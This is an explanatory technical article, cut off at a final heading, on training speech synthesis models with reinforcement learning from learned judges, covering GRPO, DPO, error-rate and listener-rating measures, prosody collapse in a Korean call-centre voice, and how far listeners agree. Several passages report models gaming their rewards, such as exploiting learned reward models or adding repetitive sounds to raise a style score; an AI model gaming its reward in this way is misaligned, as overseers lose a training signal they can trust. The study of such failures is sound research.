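# Reinforcement learning from learned judges for speech and other subjective outputs

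## What is a learned judge, and how does it differ from an answer key?

Reinforcement learning from a learned judge is a way to train a generative model on qualities that people notice but no rule defines, such as whether a synthetic voice sounds natural. Developers first train the judge, also called a reward model, on people's ratings or preferences. The generative model (the generator, or policy) then produces several versions of one output, and the judge scores each version. A training algorithm changes the generator to make higher-scoring versions more likely. The method comes from work on robots, games and text. Text-to-speech, which turns written sentences into spoken ones, is one of its harder applications. The best text-to-speech systems now seldom get a word wrong in the major languages, and much of what remains to improve is prosody (the pitch, rhythm, stress and pauses of speech).

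### One sentence through the training loop

*Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Audio8-TTS, a small voice-cloning model. Its prompt contains the text to read, such as "I'm sorry, I should have called you back", and a short recording of the voice to copy, with that recording's transcript. The model generates a group of rollouts, each a complete reading of the text. The readings differ because the model builds them piece by piece, choosing each piece at random from a set of probabilities, so one reading may pause after "sorry" while another runs straight on. Once a reading is complete, a speech recogniser transcribes it, a speaker model compares its voice with the reference recording, and, in the last stage of training, a learned judge rates the delivery. A formula combines the results into a scalar reward, a single number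 for each rollout.

From here on, only the comparison within the group matters. Suppose four readings of the apology score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The algorithm calculates each reading's advantage by subtracting the group's average, 0.7, from its score and dividing by the spread of the scores. The advantage is positive for the best reading, negative for the worst and zero for the two in the middle. The update then makes the best reading more likely and the worst less likely. This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes the wider family of methods as multiplying the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make an output more likely by a number for how good the output was. A negative number reverses the direction. The main alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), doesn't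 use this number and trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected output.

This design has some inherent limits. If all four readings earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing, so a reward is useful only when it differs between rollouts. Cai and colleagues also keep the scoring models frozen and pass no gradient back through them, so the update reinforces an above-average reading as a whole and cannot single out the word that made it better. The generator also cannot learn a delivery that it never produces; as Cai and colleagues point out, this kind of training only makes existing patterns of prosody more or less likely. Many set-ups also keep a frozen copy of the generator from before reinforcement learning and apply a penalty (the KL penalty) that grows as the new version drifts away from it.

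### How a language model writes sound

Many current text-to-speech models are language models, which predict items from a fixed list, so sound must first be converted into a sequence of such items. An audio tokenizer does this by cutting the waveform into short frames and replacing each frame with the number of the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned inventory of sound fragments. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models for text, images and audio, describes about the simplest version of this. Its tokenizer takes in 24,000 measurements of the waveform per second of audio and emits one of 4,096 codes for every 600 measurements. The result is a single sequence, like text, with 40 tokens per second, or 2,400 per minute.

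Most speech generators use more codes than that. Audio8-TTS uses 21.5 frames per second and ten codes per frame, so the apology, which lasts roughly two seconds, takes 43 frames and 430 codes. The larger part of the network predicts the first code of every frame, a much shallower part predicts the other nine, and a frozen decoder turns the codes into a waveform. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer with 12.5 frames per second, in which one codebook encodes the content and fifteen further layers encode acoustic detail and prosody.

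Other systems divide the work between two models. *The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces one such line, from Alibaba's CosyVoice to its Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS. In these systems, a language model plans the speech as tokens and a second model renders the acoustic detail. The planner's tokens come from a network trained to recognise speech, which ties them to what the voice is saying. The newest version halves the rate from 25 tokens a second to 12.5 and compensates by enlarging the codebook from 6,561 entries to 59,049. The nominal information rate still falls, from about 317 bits a second to 198, but the language model takes half as many steps and has more options at each.

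The division between planner and renderer determines which part of the system a reward can affect. Faults in the plan, such as a skipped word or a flat rhythm, often show up in the tokens. Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS therefore computes the planner's rewards before generating any audio, so it doesn't have to render every rollout. It trains the renderer in a separate stage on speaker similarity, intelligibility and perceptual quality. Some generators produce continuous acoustic features instead of discrete tokens. Reinforcement learning works on those too, though the mechanics differ.

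### The usual measures

Word error rate (WER) is the most common of these metrics. A speech recogniser transcribes the generated audio, and a program counts the word substitutions, insertions and deletions needed to turn the intended text into the transcript, then divides by the number of intended words. If the recogniser writes "should of" for "should have" in the eight-word apology, the WER is 1/8, or 12.5 per cent. Inserted words can push the WER above 100 per cent. Character error rate (CER) is the same calculation using characters, and researchers usually prefer it for Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

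Speaker similarity is a comparison of two voice embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from recordings. Two recordings of the same person should have embeddings that are close together. The score is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the generated voice and the reference voice, with a maximum of 1.

The remaining measures come from people. For a mean opinion score (MOS), listeners rate single recordings from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the experimenters average the ratings. A MOS means little outside its own test. In *TTSDS2* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2025), 200 listeners rated twenty systems on material that ranged from audiobooks to children's speech, and the human recordings averaged 3.70. In *NaturalSpeech* (2022), which used LJSpeech, a set of audiobook readings by one volunteer, the human recordings averaged 4.52. A synthetic voice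 that scored 4.0 would be above the human recordings in the first test but well below them in the second. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) treats MOS as a relative measure and asks researchers to report details such as how many ratings each sample received.

In a comparative MOS (CMOS) test, listeners compare two recordings and rate how much better one is than the other, commonly from −3 to +3. This can pick up differences that separate ratings miss. *NaturalSpeech* reports earlier systems whose MOS came close to that of human recordings while the CMOS gap stayed large and statistically significant. A gap in MOS can also disappear in direct comparison. In tests by Minixhofer and colleagues, the system Vevo scored lower than human recordings on MOS (3.36 against 3.70) but came out level with them on CMOS (0.08 ± 0.18).

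Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, turn many blind votes between pairs into one ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes a typical procedure. Listeners hear two clips of the same text, in random order and without model names, and must pick one. A statistical model (Bradley–Terry) then finds the ratings that best explain all the votes, with one system fixed at 1000. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. A system that leads another by d points should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them, so a 100-point lead corresponds to 64 per cent. Because listeners may simply prefer one voice to another, the company runs one arena in which the systems speak in their makers' own voices and another in which they all clone the same ones. Research papers tend to use fewer votes. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (Shin, Ahn and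 colleagues, 2025) ranks Korean call-centre voices on 596 votes from 27 people, who could also declare a tie.

### An answer to compare with

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check whether an answer is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a language model that learned to reason largely by this method, describes the standard example. The model must write its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a rule can compare it with the known solution. The reward for a correct answer does not depend on how the model reached it.

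Part of the apology can be tested the same way, because the intended words are known. But a reading can get every word right and still be a bad apology. It might sound breezy, or stress "you" so that it sounds like an accusation. *GSRM* (Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2026) has raters score separately how expressive a voice is and whether the expression suits the context. The breezy reading could score well on expressiveness and fail on context.

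Prosody can be measured, but nobody can supply the correct values. For every vowel, Shen and colleagues extract the average pitch, how much the pitch varies, whether it rises or falls, the loudness and the duration. Minixhofer and colleagues call speech synthesis "one-to-many" because a text has a large range of acceptable readings rather than a single true one. Researchers sometimes measure the distance between a generated pitch curve and that of a human recording. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Position*, a paper on how the field should evaluate text-to-speech, that this measure ignores rhythm, stress and intensity and agrees poorly with listeners' judgments.

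Word accuracy is also a poor proxy for the other qualities of speech. Across the twenty systems and four kinds of material in *TTSDS2*, the rank correlation between word error rate (WER) and listeners' ratings lay between −0.11 and −0.45. Fewer errors went with higher ratings, but the relation was weak.

For speech, an answer key can rely on a neural network, just as a learned judge does. In Audio8-TTS, the WER comes from Whisper, a neural speech recogniser, for every language but Chinese, and the speaker similarity comes from another neural network. Both networks make mistakes; a recogniser, for example, can mis-transcribe audio that any listener would understand. As Yang and colleagues note, a score from a neural model depends on the model's biases as well as on the speech.

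The two kinds of reward differ in whether there is a right answer to compare with. When Whisper mistranscribes "should have", a person with the script can identify the error in seconds. WER is therefore a checkable reward, even though the speech recognizer used to measure it makes mistakes. If a learned judge rates a reading as unnatural, the rating can only be checked by asking more listeners, who may disagree with one another.

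Speaker similarity is only partly checkable. With a reference recording, whether two voices belong to the same person has a definite answer, but how alike they sound is a matter of degree. Yang and colleagues point out that the networks that produce the similarity score were trained to distinguish speakers, not to grade resemblance; beyond a certain level, a higher score makes little audible difference.

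The judge in Audio8-TTS belongs with the judged rewards, though it is even harder to classify because it scores each rollout against a human recording of the same sentence, which closely resembles an answer key. The recording is only one of many good readings, and the criteria for which differences from it matter come from a blind listening study of six speech systems. An apology that is as sincere as the recorded one but has a different melody is not guaranteed a high score.

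Writers on speech sometimes classify methods differently. *EmphTTS* (2026), for example, separates methods that need people's preferences from methods with automatic rewards. A learned judge fits both categories because it automatically applies a standard learned from people.

### From human comparisons to answer keys and back

In this line of work, the learned judge came before the answer key. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing programs on goals that nobody could write down as a formula. They showed people two video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. They trained a model, the judge, to predict these choices by scoring each clip, and trained the robot or game-playing program to earn high scores. As with Elo ratings, the difference between two clips' scores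 gave the probability that a person would prefer one to the other. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Asking a person about every attempt would have taken far too much time, but with the judge, people saw less than one per cent of them.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text, for tasks "defined only by human judgment". About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of a passage. With 60,000, models learned to summarise by copying whole sentences. Raters liked these summaries, though the paper acknowledges that they may have relied on simple rules of thumb that the models exploited. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) used about 80 contractors and checked their work more closely. People preferred the summaries of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of a model nine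 times larger that had only imitated human examples. The project also tested how far a generator can be optimised against its judge. Past a certain point, the summaries got worse while training kept raising their scores. InstructGPT followed in March 2022. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, treats its three steps as canonical: imitate human demonstrations, train a reward model on human comparisons, then run reinforcement learning against that model.

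Much of the field then switched to answer keys. *Tulu 3* (2024) named the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and described it as the existing method with a verification function in place of the reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* made it famous two months later. Its developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen generators exploit them during long training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later revisions cover the model, reports that the final training stage still used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, which no rule could judge. Reinforcement learning has since become the main use of computing in building a model. Lambert cites an analysts' estimate that post-training, of which it is the largest part, rose from 5 per cent of the combined computing of Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2024 to 55 per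 cent at the end of 2026.

Researchers then turned to tasks that have no answer key. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a paper on storytelling, identifies designing the reward as the hard part when there is no true answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys one approach, breaking quality into written criteria and having a model score each one, and lists systems that do this for creative writing. However, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds that off-the-shelf models used as judges consistently underrate expert human writing relative to fluent machine prose, so a generator trained on their scores would learn to write worse.

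Speech followed the same sequence on a smaller scale. The GRPO work from the spring and summer of 2025 that Shin and colleagues review mainly rewarded low error rates and a close match to the speaker's voice, and in one case also used an automatic quality score. Researchers added judges of naturalness later. Audio8-TTS went through both phases in a single training run, with a first stage on word error rate and speaker similarity and a second stage with the judge. Each stage was followed by a blind listening test. Listeners rated the model about the same after the first stage as before it, and substantially higher after the second.

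## What goes wrong when speech is trained only on what can be checked?

Listeners noticed no harm from the first stage of Audio8-TTS's training. But when Shin and colleagues trained a Korean call-centre voice on similar rewards, its error rate fell and its delivery became almost monotone, a failure called prosody collapse.

### The call-centre voice

Shin and colleagues started from Llasa-1B, a speech-generating language model with about a billion parameters. They trained it on about 36,000 hours of Korean speech, then on 18 hours of one call-centre agent talking to customers, to give it a conversational style. The resulting model already made few mistakes, with a character error rate (CER) of 2.90 per cent.

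They then applied GRPO with a reward that comes entirely from a speech recogniser. One ingredient is the CER, c. The other, ℓ, is the average negative log-likelihood, which is low when the recogniser assigns a high probability to the right text. Two formulas turn these into utilities between 0 and 1, and a weighted harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two, combines them:

U_c = 1 − tanh(τ_c · c)

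U_ℓ = exp(−ℓ / τ_ℓ)

R = 1 / (0.6/U_c + 0.4/U_ℓ)

The constants τ_c and τ_ℓ set how quickly the utilities change with c and ℓ. Pitch, rhythm and pauses affect R only if they change the recogniser's output.

Training used 1.6 million text prompts. The test used 50 sentences from real calls, and 27 listeners chose which of two anonymous clips had the more natural pitch and flow. Their 596 votes covered nine systems, three of them commercial.

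| Model | CER (%) | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.90 | 1150 |
| GRPO on CER and likelihood | 2.20 | 754 |
| GRPO with speaker similarity added | 42.63 | 879 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.80 | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60 | 1190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30 | 1064 |

The model trained with GRPO had the lowest error rate in the study but also the lowest listener rating, below all three commercial voices (849 to 1047). The starting model was rated 396 Elo points higher than the GRPO model, which means it would win about 91 per cent of votes against it.

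The evidence on pitch is weaker. Shin and colleagues plot the distribution of pitch before and after training, and it is visibly narrower afterwards, but they don't report the size of the change. Even that number would not settle the matter, because differences in pitch only weakly predict how different readings sound. In *Measuring Prosody Diversity in Zero-Shot TTS* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2025), raters judged how different the two readings in each pair sounded, and their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the difference in pitch. The evidence for collapse is therefore mainly the listeners' votes.

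To counter the monotony, the team added speaker similarity to the reward, with a weight of 0.2. Similarity rose, but the model often failed to produce the token that ends an utterance, so it kept speaking after reading the text. Shin and colleagues suspect that this was partly reward gaming. Unstable training is at least as good an explanation, because CER still carried half the weight and a reading full of extra characters should have scored badly. Listeners rated this model 125 points above the plain GRPO model, even though its error rate was about 19 times as high.

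### Two hundred preferences per round

Shin and colleagues proposed fixing this with DPO on human choices. In each of three rounds, the current model generated new pairs of readings, people picked the more natural reading in each of 200 pairs, and the team trained the model on those choices. They conclude that this restores the prosody that GRPO removes.

Their table supports less than that. Round 1 began from the starting model, not the collapsed one, so DPO never repaired a flattened voice. The paper describes round 1's rating of 1097 as a rise, but it is a rise only from the GRPO model's rating and is 54 points below the starting model's. Round 2 beat the starting model by 40 points, or about 56 per cent of votes, but round 3 ended 86 points below it. All three rounds had a higher CER than the starting model.

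Even that one win is uncertain. The paper reports no confidence intervals, but if the votes were spread evenly, each system took part in about 130 comparisons, and chance alone could move its rating by roughly 60 points either way. Round 2's lead could be noise of this kind, though the GRPO model's fall is far too large to be. Shin and colleagues suggest that the model learned less from later rounds because the paired readings had become more alike. That would explain a plateau after round 2, but not a drop of 126 points.

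GRPO also used far more training data than DPO, with 1.6 million prompts compared with 600 preference pairs. With so little training, the DPO model may have changed too little to collapse. To separate the effect of the method from that of the reward, the team would have needed another GRPO run with a reward for prosody.

### How a reward that ignores prosody can flatten it

Prosody must be connected with the recogniser's score, because it changes in training even though it earns no reward itself. If the two were unrelated, lively readings would score above the group's average as often as below it, and the updates would roughly cancel, leaving prosody about as it was.

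GRPO's arithmetic explains part of the problem. A good generator reads most sentences correctly, so its rollouts often have the same CER. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) plots the two parts of a nearly identical reward for about 8,000 outputs. In most cases the CER part was at its maximum of 1, and only the likelihood part varied. GRPO then divides by the spread of the group, which magnifies whatever differences remain. Four readings that score 0.96, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.94 receive the same advantages as four that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. A slight difference in the recogniser's confidence can therefore affect training as much as a skipped word, and the update applies to the whole reading, including its melody.

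Flatter readings are presumably slightly easier for the recogniser on average, but Shin and colleagues did not test this. A simple test would be to compare the likelihood with the pitch range across many readings of one sentence. *SpeechSense* (2026), which describes a collection of synthetic speech in different tones of voice, provides some indirect support. It reports that Whisper had a WER of 7.98 per cent on sarcastic test clips and 3.70 per cent on the test set overall, and attributes the gap to recognisers being optimised for neutral speech. Some of those errors may instead come from the synthetic audio, since a sarcastic synthetic voice may also slur its words.

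Training can also narrow a generator's range without any such bias. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) studies language models that learn mathematics and coding from checkable rewards. It groups solutions into strategies, which are sets of outputs whose probabilities rise or fall together in an update. The paper proves that, under typical training settings, GRPO moves nearly all the probability for a problem onto a single strategy, even when several would work. A fixed KL penalty does not prevent this if the best strategy's reward is far enough ahead of the next best's, relative to the penalty's weight.

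Applying this to speech, with deliveries in place of strategies, is again an inference. It would also explain only half of what happened in Korean, because a generator that converges on one delivery per sentence could converge on a lively one. For that delivery to be flat, the recogniser also has to score flat speech higher.

### Other systems, for and against

The best-controlled test is in Mandarin. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on television drama, then ran GRPO from that model three times, each with a different reward. The first reward was CER alone. The second was a style score, which measures how well the generated reading helps a large speech model predict a human recording of the same line. The third combined the two and gave no reward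 to any reading with a CER above 20 per cent. Forty-eight annotators then rated, from 0.5 to 5, how well the delivery suited the character and scene.

Before reinforcement learning, the model had a rating of 3.18 and a CER of 3.33 per cent. Training on CER alone cut CER to 0.78 per cent but lowered the rating to 2.33, and Ren and colleagues describe the speech as flatter and less expressive. When trained on the style score alone, the model added repetitive sounds to the ends of its lines, CER rose to 61 per cent and the rating fell to 1.15. The combined reward gave a CER of 1.13 per cent and a rating of 3.58. Because only the reward changed, this is stronger evidence than the Korean study offers that the reward causes the damage. However, the listening test used only 30 cases, the paper does not measure pitch, and the material was drama, where flat delivery matters most.

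Developers of commercial systems report the same trade-off. Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, write that pushing error rates lower "consistently comes at the expense of speech naturalness and expressiveness", but they give no figures for the loss. Their reward includes terms for varied output and plausible pauses. They also leave dialects and style instructions out of the first phase of reinforcement learning, to avoid training on qualities the reward does not capture. The finished system has a higher English error rate than the older Qwen3-TTS, 1.54 per cent against 1.24, yet it ranked first on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in July 2026.

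Yang, Han and colleagues measured a related loss of variety between readings of the same sentence. They converted each reading into a string of sound codes and counted the edits needed to turn one string into another. This count correlated at 0.77 with raters' judgments of prosodic difference. After DPO on pairs chosen for intelligibility, CosyVoice 2's readings differed from one another by almost 19 per cent less, and those of another system, MaskGCT, by about 3 per cent less. Some of the lost variety may have been mistakes, since a skipped word also counts as edits. But the result suggests that DPO, like GRPO, reduces prosodic variety.

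Liu and colleagues trained CosyVoice 2 with the same reward formula and the same 0.6 and 0.4 weights as the Korean reward, again using scores from Whisper, but its naturalness improved instead of collapsing. Ten native speakers per language rated its speech more natural in all four languages tested, including Korean, and the English rating rose from 4.22 to 4.43. They also trained Llasa-1B, the model that Shin and colleagues built on, and reported no collapse but no significant gain in naturalness, although its Chinese CER fell from 7.73 to 1.30 per cent.

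Variety may still have been lost, as in the DPO experiment, because listeners who rate one clip at a time cannot tell whether the readings have all become alike. But this result does show that the reward formula alone doesn't determine the outcome. The amount of training also differed, with Liu and colleagues using 4,000 sentences and Shin and colleagues using 400 times as many prompts. Liu and colleagues set the weight of the KL penalty at 0.1, a hundred times the value in the Mandarin experiment. The Korean paper does not report a weight.

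The starting error rates also differed. CosyVoice 2 began with a Korean CER of 8.58 per cent on its test set and had plenty of audible errors to remove, while the call-centre voice began at 2.90 per cent on its own sentences. A recogniser's score may help while rollouts differ in real mistakes, but do harm once they differ mostly in how plainly they are spoken. This is a guess, because none of these studies varied the starting error rate, the length of training and the penalty separately.

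### A better answer key for Japanese

Some faults come from checking the wrong thing, and a more precise check can fix them. In Japanese, for example, many kanji (characters borrowed from Chinese) have several readings. The word 辛い is *karai* when it means "spicy" and *tsurai* when it means "painful". If a generator picks the wrong reading, an ordinary recogniser may still write 辛い, so the transcript doesn't show the error. A correct pronunciation can also lose marks if the recogniser spells the word another way.

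*Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ordinary recogniser with a version of Whisper that outputs only kana, the characters that spell out Japanese sounds. The reward is based on comparing the recogniser's transcript with the correct kana reading. On real recordings, the recogniser's error rate is just under 1 per cent.

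The team trained a half-billion-parameter model on about 130,000 sentences, each written to require a particular reading of a kanji. They ran GRPO once with each recogniser and kept everything else the same. They compared the resulting models with one trained by imitation on roughly twice as much of this material, and checked the results with a second kana recogniser that was not used in training.

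| Training | Misread kanji (%) | Misread kanji, second recogniser (%) | Ordinary CER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.77 | 16.69 | 6.08 |
| Imitation | 7.61 | 13.77 | 5.20 |
| GRPO, ordinary transcript | 9.65 | 14.78 | 4.10 |
| GRPO, kana transcript | 7.17 | 11.52 | 4.15 |

Both misreading columns are error rates over the characters of the target reading. The kana reward cut them by about a quarter relative to the ordinary reward, or by 22 per cent when measured with the second recogniser. Ordinary CER differs little between the two runs. The kana run also reached its best checkpoint after 4,000 steps, compared with 18,000 for the ordinary run.

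The more precise kana reward still needed a KL penalty. Without one, it more than doubled the average output length within a few thousand steps, while the ordinary reward changed the length only moderately. With a penalty weight of 0.04, the length stayed close to that of the starting model. Speaker similarity and automatic quality scores barely changed, but Zhu and colleagues ran no listening test and did not measure pitch, so their results are not evidence for or against prosody collapse. Kana also do not mark pitch accent. For example, the words for "chopsticks" and "bridge" have the same kana spelling, *hashi*, and differ only in pitch.

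Other checkable rewards cover parts of prosody. *SwanVoice* (2026) scores speech sounds along with tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish Chinese words. *VoiceTTA* (2026) rewards a reading when its pitch varies about as much, relative to its average, as the pitch of a reference recording. This penalises a monotone, but a voice could get the full reward with its rises and falls in the wrong places.

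*M5-TTS* (2026) includes a reward for pauses. It also matches each wrong character to the stretch of audio that contains it and adjusts the advantage there, instead of penalizing the whole utterance. In principle, the penalty for one mispronounced word should then have less effect on the melody of the rest of the sentence.

*EmphTTS* goes furthest, with a reward for stressing the word marked in the script. GRPO trains only the length predictor, which chooses how long the utterance will last, and a stress recogniser checks the result. Stress accuracy, measured with a different detector, rose from 0.67 to 0.75 (1 is perfect), and word errors on a general test fell from 4.82 to 3.30 per cent. Listeners preferred the stress in the new version by 43.7 per cent to 30.0. Against a simpler fine-tuned model without the separate length predictor, however, the preference was 35.5 to 32.5, which is not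 statistically significant. The reward also requires someone to mark the right word in advance, and ordinary text has no such marks.

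## How far do human listeners agree about speech?

When nobody can specify the right delivery in advance, the training signal has to come from listeners, and they often disagree about which of two readings sounds better.

### Choosing between two readings

For *SpeechJudge*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 99,000 pairs of synthetic readings in Chinese, English and a mixture of the two. Over two months, 69 professional annotators marked which reading in each pair sounded more natural. The paper groups their answers into A, B or a tie. Two annotators judged each pair, and a third joined if they disagreed.

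The table shows the percentage of pairs at each level of agreement. In regular pairs, the generator copied a voice from an ordinary recording. In expressive pairs, it copied emotional, accented or whispered speech, or a video-game character's voice.

| Level | Answers | All | Regular | Expressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agreement | All the same | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.3 |
| Weak agreement | Two the same, with a tie on one side (A, A, tie or tie, tie, A) | 17.2 | 14.6 | 23.3 |
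| Weak disagreement | Two against one (A, A, B) | 19.1 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| Full disagreement | A, B and tie | 12.3 | 10.4 | 16.6 |

Full agreement is a weaker standard than it sounds, because it nearly always means that just two people gave the same answer. The third person joined only after the first two disagreed. Two people choosing at random among three answers would agree a third of the time.

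Annotators agreed less about expressive speech than about regular speech, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that expressive speech is harder to judge. The table shows that one annotator chose A and another chose B almost as often on regular pairs (30.9 per cent) as on expressive ones (32.4 per cent). The larger difference was in pairs where one annotator heard a difference and another called a tie, with no two-against-one split. These made up 25.0 per cent of regular pairs and 39.9 per cent of expressive ones. Sentences that mix Chinese and English also lower the agreement on expressive speech. Two randomly chosen annotators gave the same answer only 36.3 per cent of the time on these sentences, compared with about 50 per cent for expressive speech in a single language.

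Annotators agree more often when ties are excluded. Among the 79,000 pairs with a majority preference, two randomly chosen annotators agreed 69.0 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues compare this with 72.6 per cent for the text comparisons behind InstructGPT and 65.3 per cent for a collection of image comparisons, so speech does not seem unusually subjective.

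Agreement varied more with language than with speaking style. For regular speech, it was 74.4 per cent in Chinese and 61.7 per cent in English; for expressive speech, it was 73.0 per cent in Chinese and 59.9 per cent in English. The annotators were mostly native Mandarin speakers who had passed an English examination, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap between languages to this.

The 69 per cent also limits how well any judge can predict one listener's choice. If a share p of listeners prefers one of two readings, two listeners chosen at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If that probability averages 0.69 over many pairs of readings, the majority's share averages at most about 81 per cent. A judge that always picked the majority's favourite would therefore still be wrong about roughly one listener in five. The paper does not include this calculation, and it avoids the problem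 by testing judges only on pairs where all listeners agreed.

### How well could a perfect judge do?

Shen and colleagues collected ratings instead of choices. Raters scored how human-like the voice sounded in synthetic conversations of about 49 seconds, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each recording had an average of 6.8 raters. A second set of 490 conversations came from a different model and had at least five raters each. To measure consistency, the team randomly split each recording's raters into two groups and correlated the two groups' average ratings. The correlation was 0.533 for the first set and 0.532 for the second.

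This correlation is a useful benchmark for how closely an automatic judge can match people, but it is not the "empirical upper bound" that the paper calls it. It compares two noisy averages, each from about three or four people. Shen and colleagues compare the judge with the average of all the raters, which is less noisy, and a judge's scores need not contain the same noise as a small group's ratings.

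The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, estimates the reliability of the full average from the correlation r between its halves. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between recordings:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r) = 2 × 0.533 / 1.533 ≈ 0.70

A judge that knew the real differences exactly would still not correlate perfectly with the listeners' average, because the average contains noise. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, prove that the highest correlation to expect is the square root of the reliability:

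ceiling = √0.70 ≈ 0.83

Neither result appears in the paper by Shen and colleagues, but both follow from its 0.533 if the two halves are equally reliable and raters make independent errors. The first assumption is nearly true, though an odd number of raters cannot split evenly, which makes the estimate slightly too low. The second is less safe, because raters may share a prejudice or misunderstand the instructions in the same way. The formula would then count their shared error as a real difference, and a judge could approach 0.83 partly by reproducing that error.

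The correction changes how good the judge looks. The judge's best correlation with people, 0.465 on the second set, is close to a limit of 0.53 but far from a limit of 0.83.

Pieper and Voran calculated ceilings for 18 tests of speech, images and video, and found values from 0.86 to 0.99. Their formula suggests why the conversations come out lower:

ceiling = √(V / (V + s/n))

V is the variance of true quality across the recordings, s is the average variance of individual votes on one recording, and n is the number of votes. s averaged 0.64 across the 18 tests, which with seven votes per recording gives a ceiling of 0.96 when V is 1 but 0.83 when V is 0.2. Pieper and Voran used only tests whose average ratings spanned the whole scale. A single text-to-speech system produced all the conversations in Shen and colleagues' main set, so those conversations probably differed much less in quality.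 The same listeners can therefore look less reliable when the recordings are closer in quality.

### Noise and taste

Some disagreement is noise, meaning that the same listener would answer differently on another day. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) lists likely causes in online tests, including playback equipment, volume, background noise, lapses of attention and mistaken clicks. Other disagreement is a difference in taste, where two people hear the same recording clearly but want different things from it. To separate the two, researchers would have to play the same recording to the same person more than once. The agreement figures above compare different people, so they include both kinds of disagreement.

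Averaging ratings works well against noise, because the variance that noise adds to the average shrinks in proportion to the number of raters. In *ParsVoice* (2025), which describes a collection of Persian speech, individual listeners agreed only moderately on quality, scoring 0.418 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but the average of seven listeners had a reliability of 0.819. For speaker similarity, individual agreement was 0.146, and the average of seven had a reliability of only 0.591.

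Averaging ratings hides differences in taste. Suppose half of all listeners rate a breathy voice 5 and the other half rate it 1. With enough listeners, the average settles at 3, the same as for a voice that everyone finds mediocre. A judge trained on averages learns to give both voices the same score. If tastes differ between groups, the average also depends on which group the researchers recruited, and adding listeners from the same group only gives a more precise estimate of that group's average.

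Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, found such a group difference. They took English sentences spoken by 20 Japanese learners and four Americans, and processed each recording in several ways. 160 native speakers of English and 160 native speakers of Japanese rated the results from 1 to 5. When asked simply how natural the speech sounded, English speakers gave the learners' recordings an average of 2.75 and Japanese speakers gave them 3.33, even without resynthesis. The two groups rated the Americans' recordings almost the same, at 4.28 and 4.23.

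The two groups came from different recruitment websites, which could also affect ratings. But if the Japanese listeners were more generous in general, they should have rated the Americans higher too. Onda and colleagues suggest that greater exposure to the accent makes it sound more natural. A panel with equal numbers from each group would give the learners an average of about 3.04, which matches neither group's rating.

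The wording of the question had an even larger effect. Japanese listeners gave the learners' recordings, all of human speakers, 3.65 when asked how human-like they sounded and 2.78 when asked how natural they sounded "as native speech". A judge trained on answers to the second question would learn to penalise an accent, even if its developers wanted to remove only mechanical faults. Onda and colleagues found that UTMOS, a widely used automatic predictor of MOS, tends to give lower scores to people with stronger accents. They warn that training a generator on such scores could unintentionally remove accents from its speech.

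Pieper and Voran's proof holds even if individual raters are harsh or lenient, as long as these biases cancel out across all potential raters. Whether the biases cancel out depends on whose opinion the score is meant to represent. Zhang and colleagues say their data mainly represent the preferences of Chinese and Chinese–English bilingual listeners. The *ParsVoice* ratings came from 22 unpaid volunteers with an average age of 28.6, who were found through university groups and personal contacts. Neither group is a random sample of the people who will hear the generated speech.

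*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* advises researchers to choose listeners qualified for the question under test and, where necessary, to screen online participants. Onda and colleagues screened listeners by including two recordings with a completely constant pitch and keeping only those who gave each a rating of 1 or 2. This removes people who aren't paying attention, but it would also remove attentive listeners who don't mind a monotone.

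### The other recordings in the test

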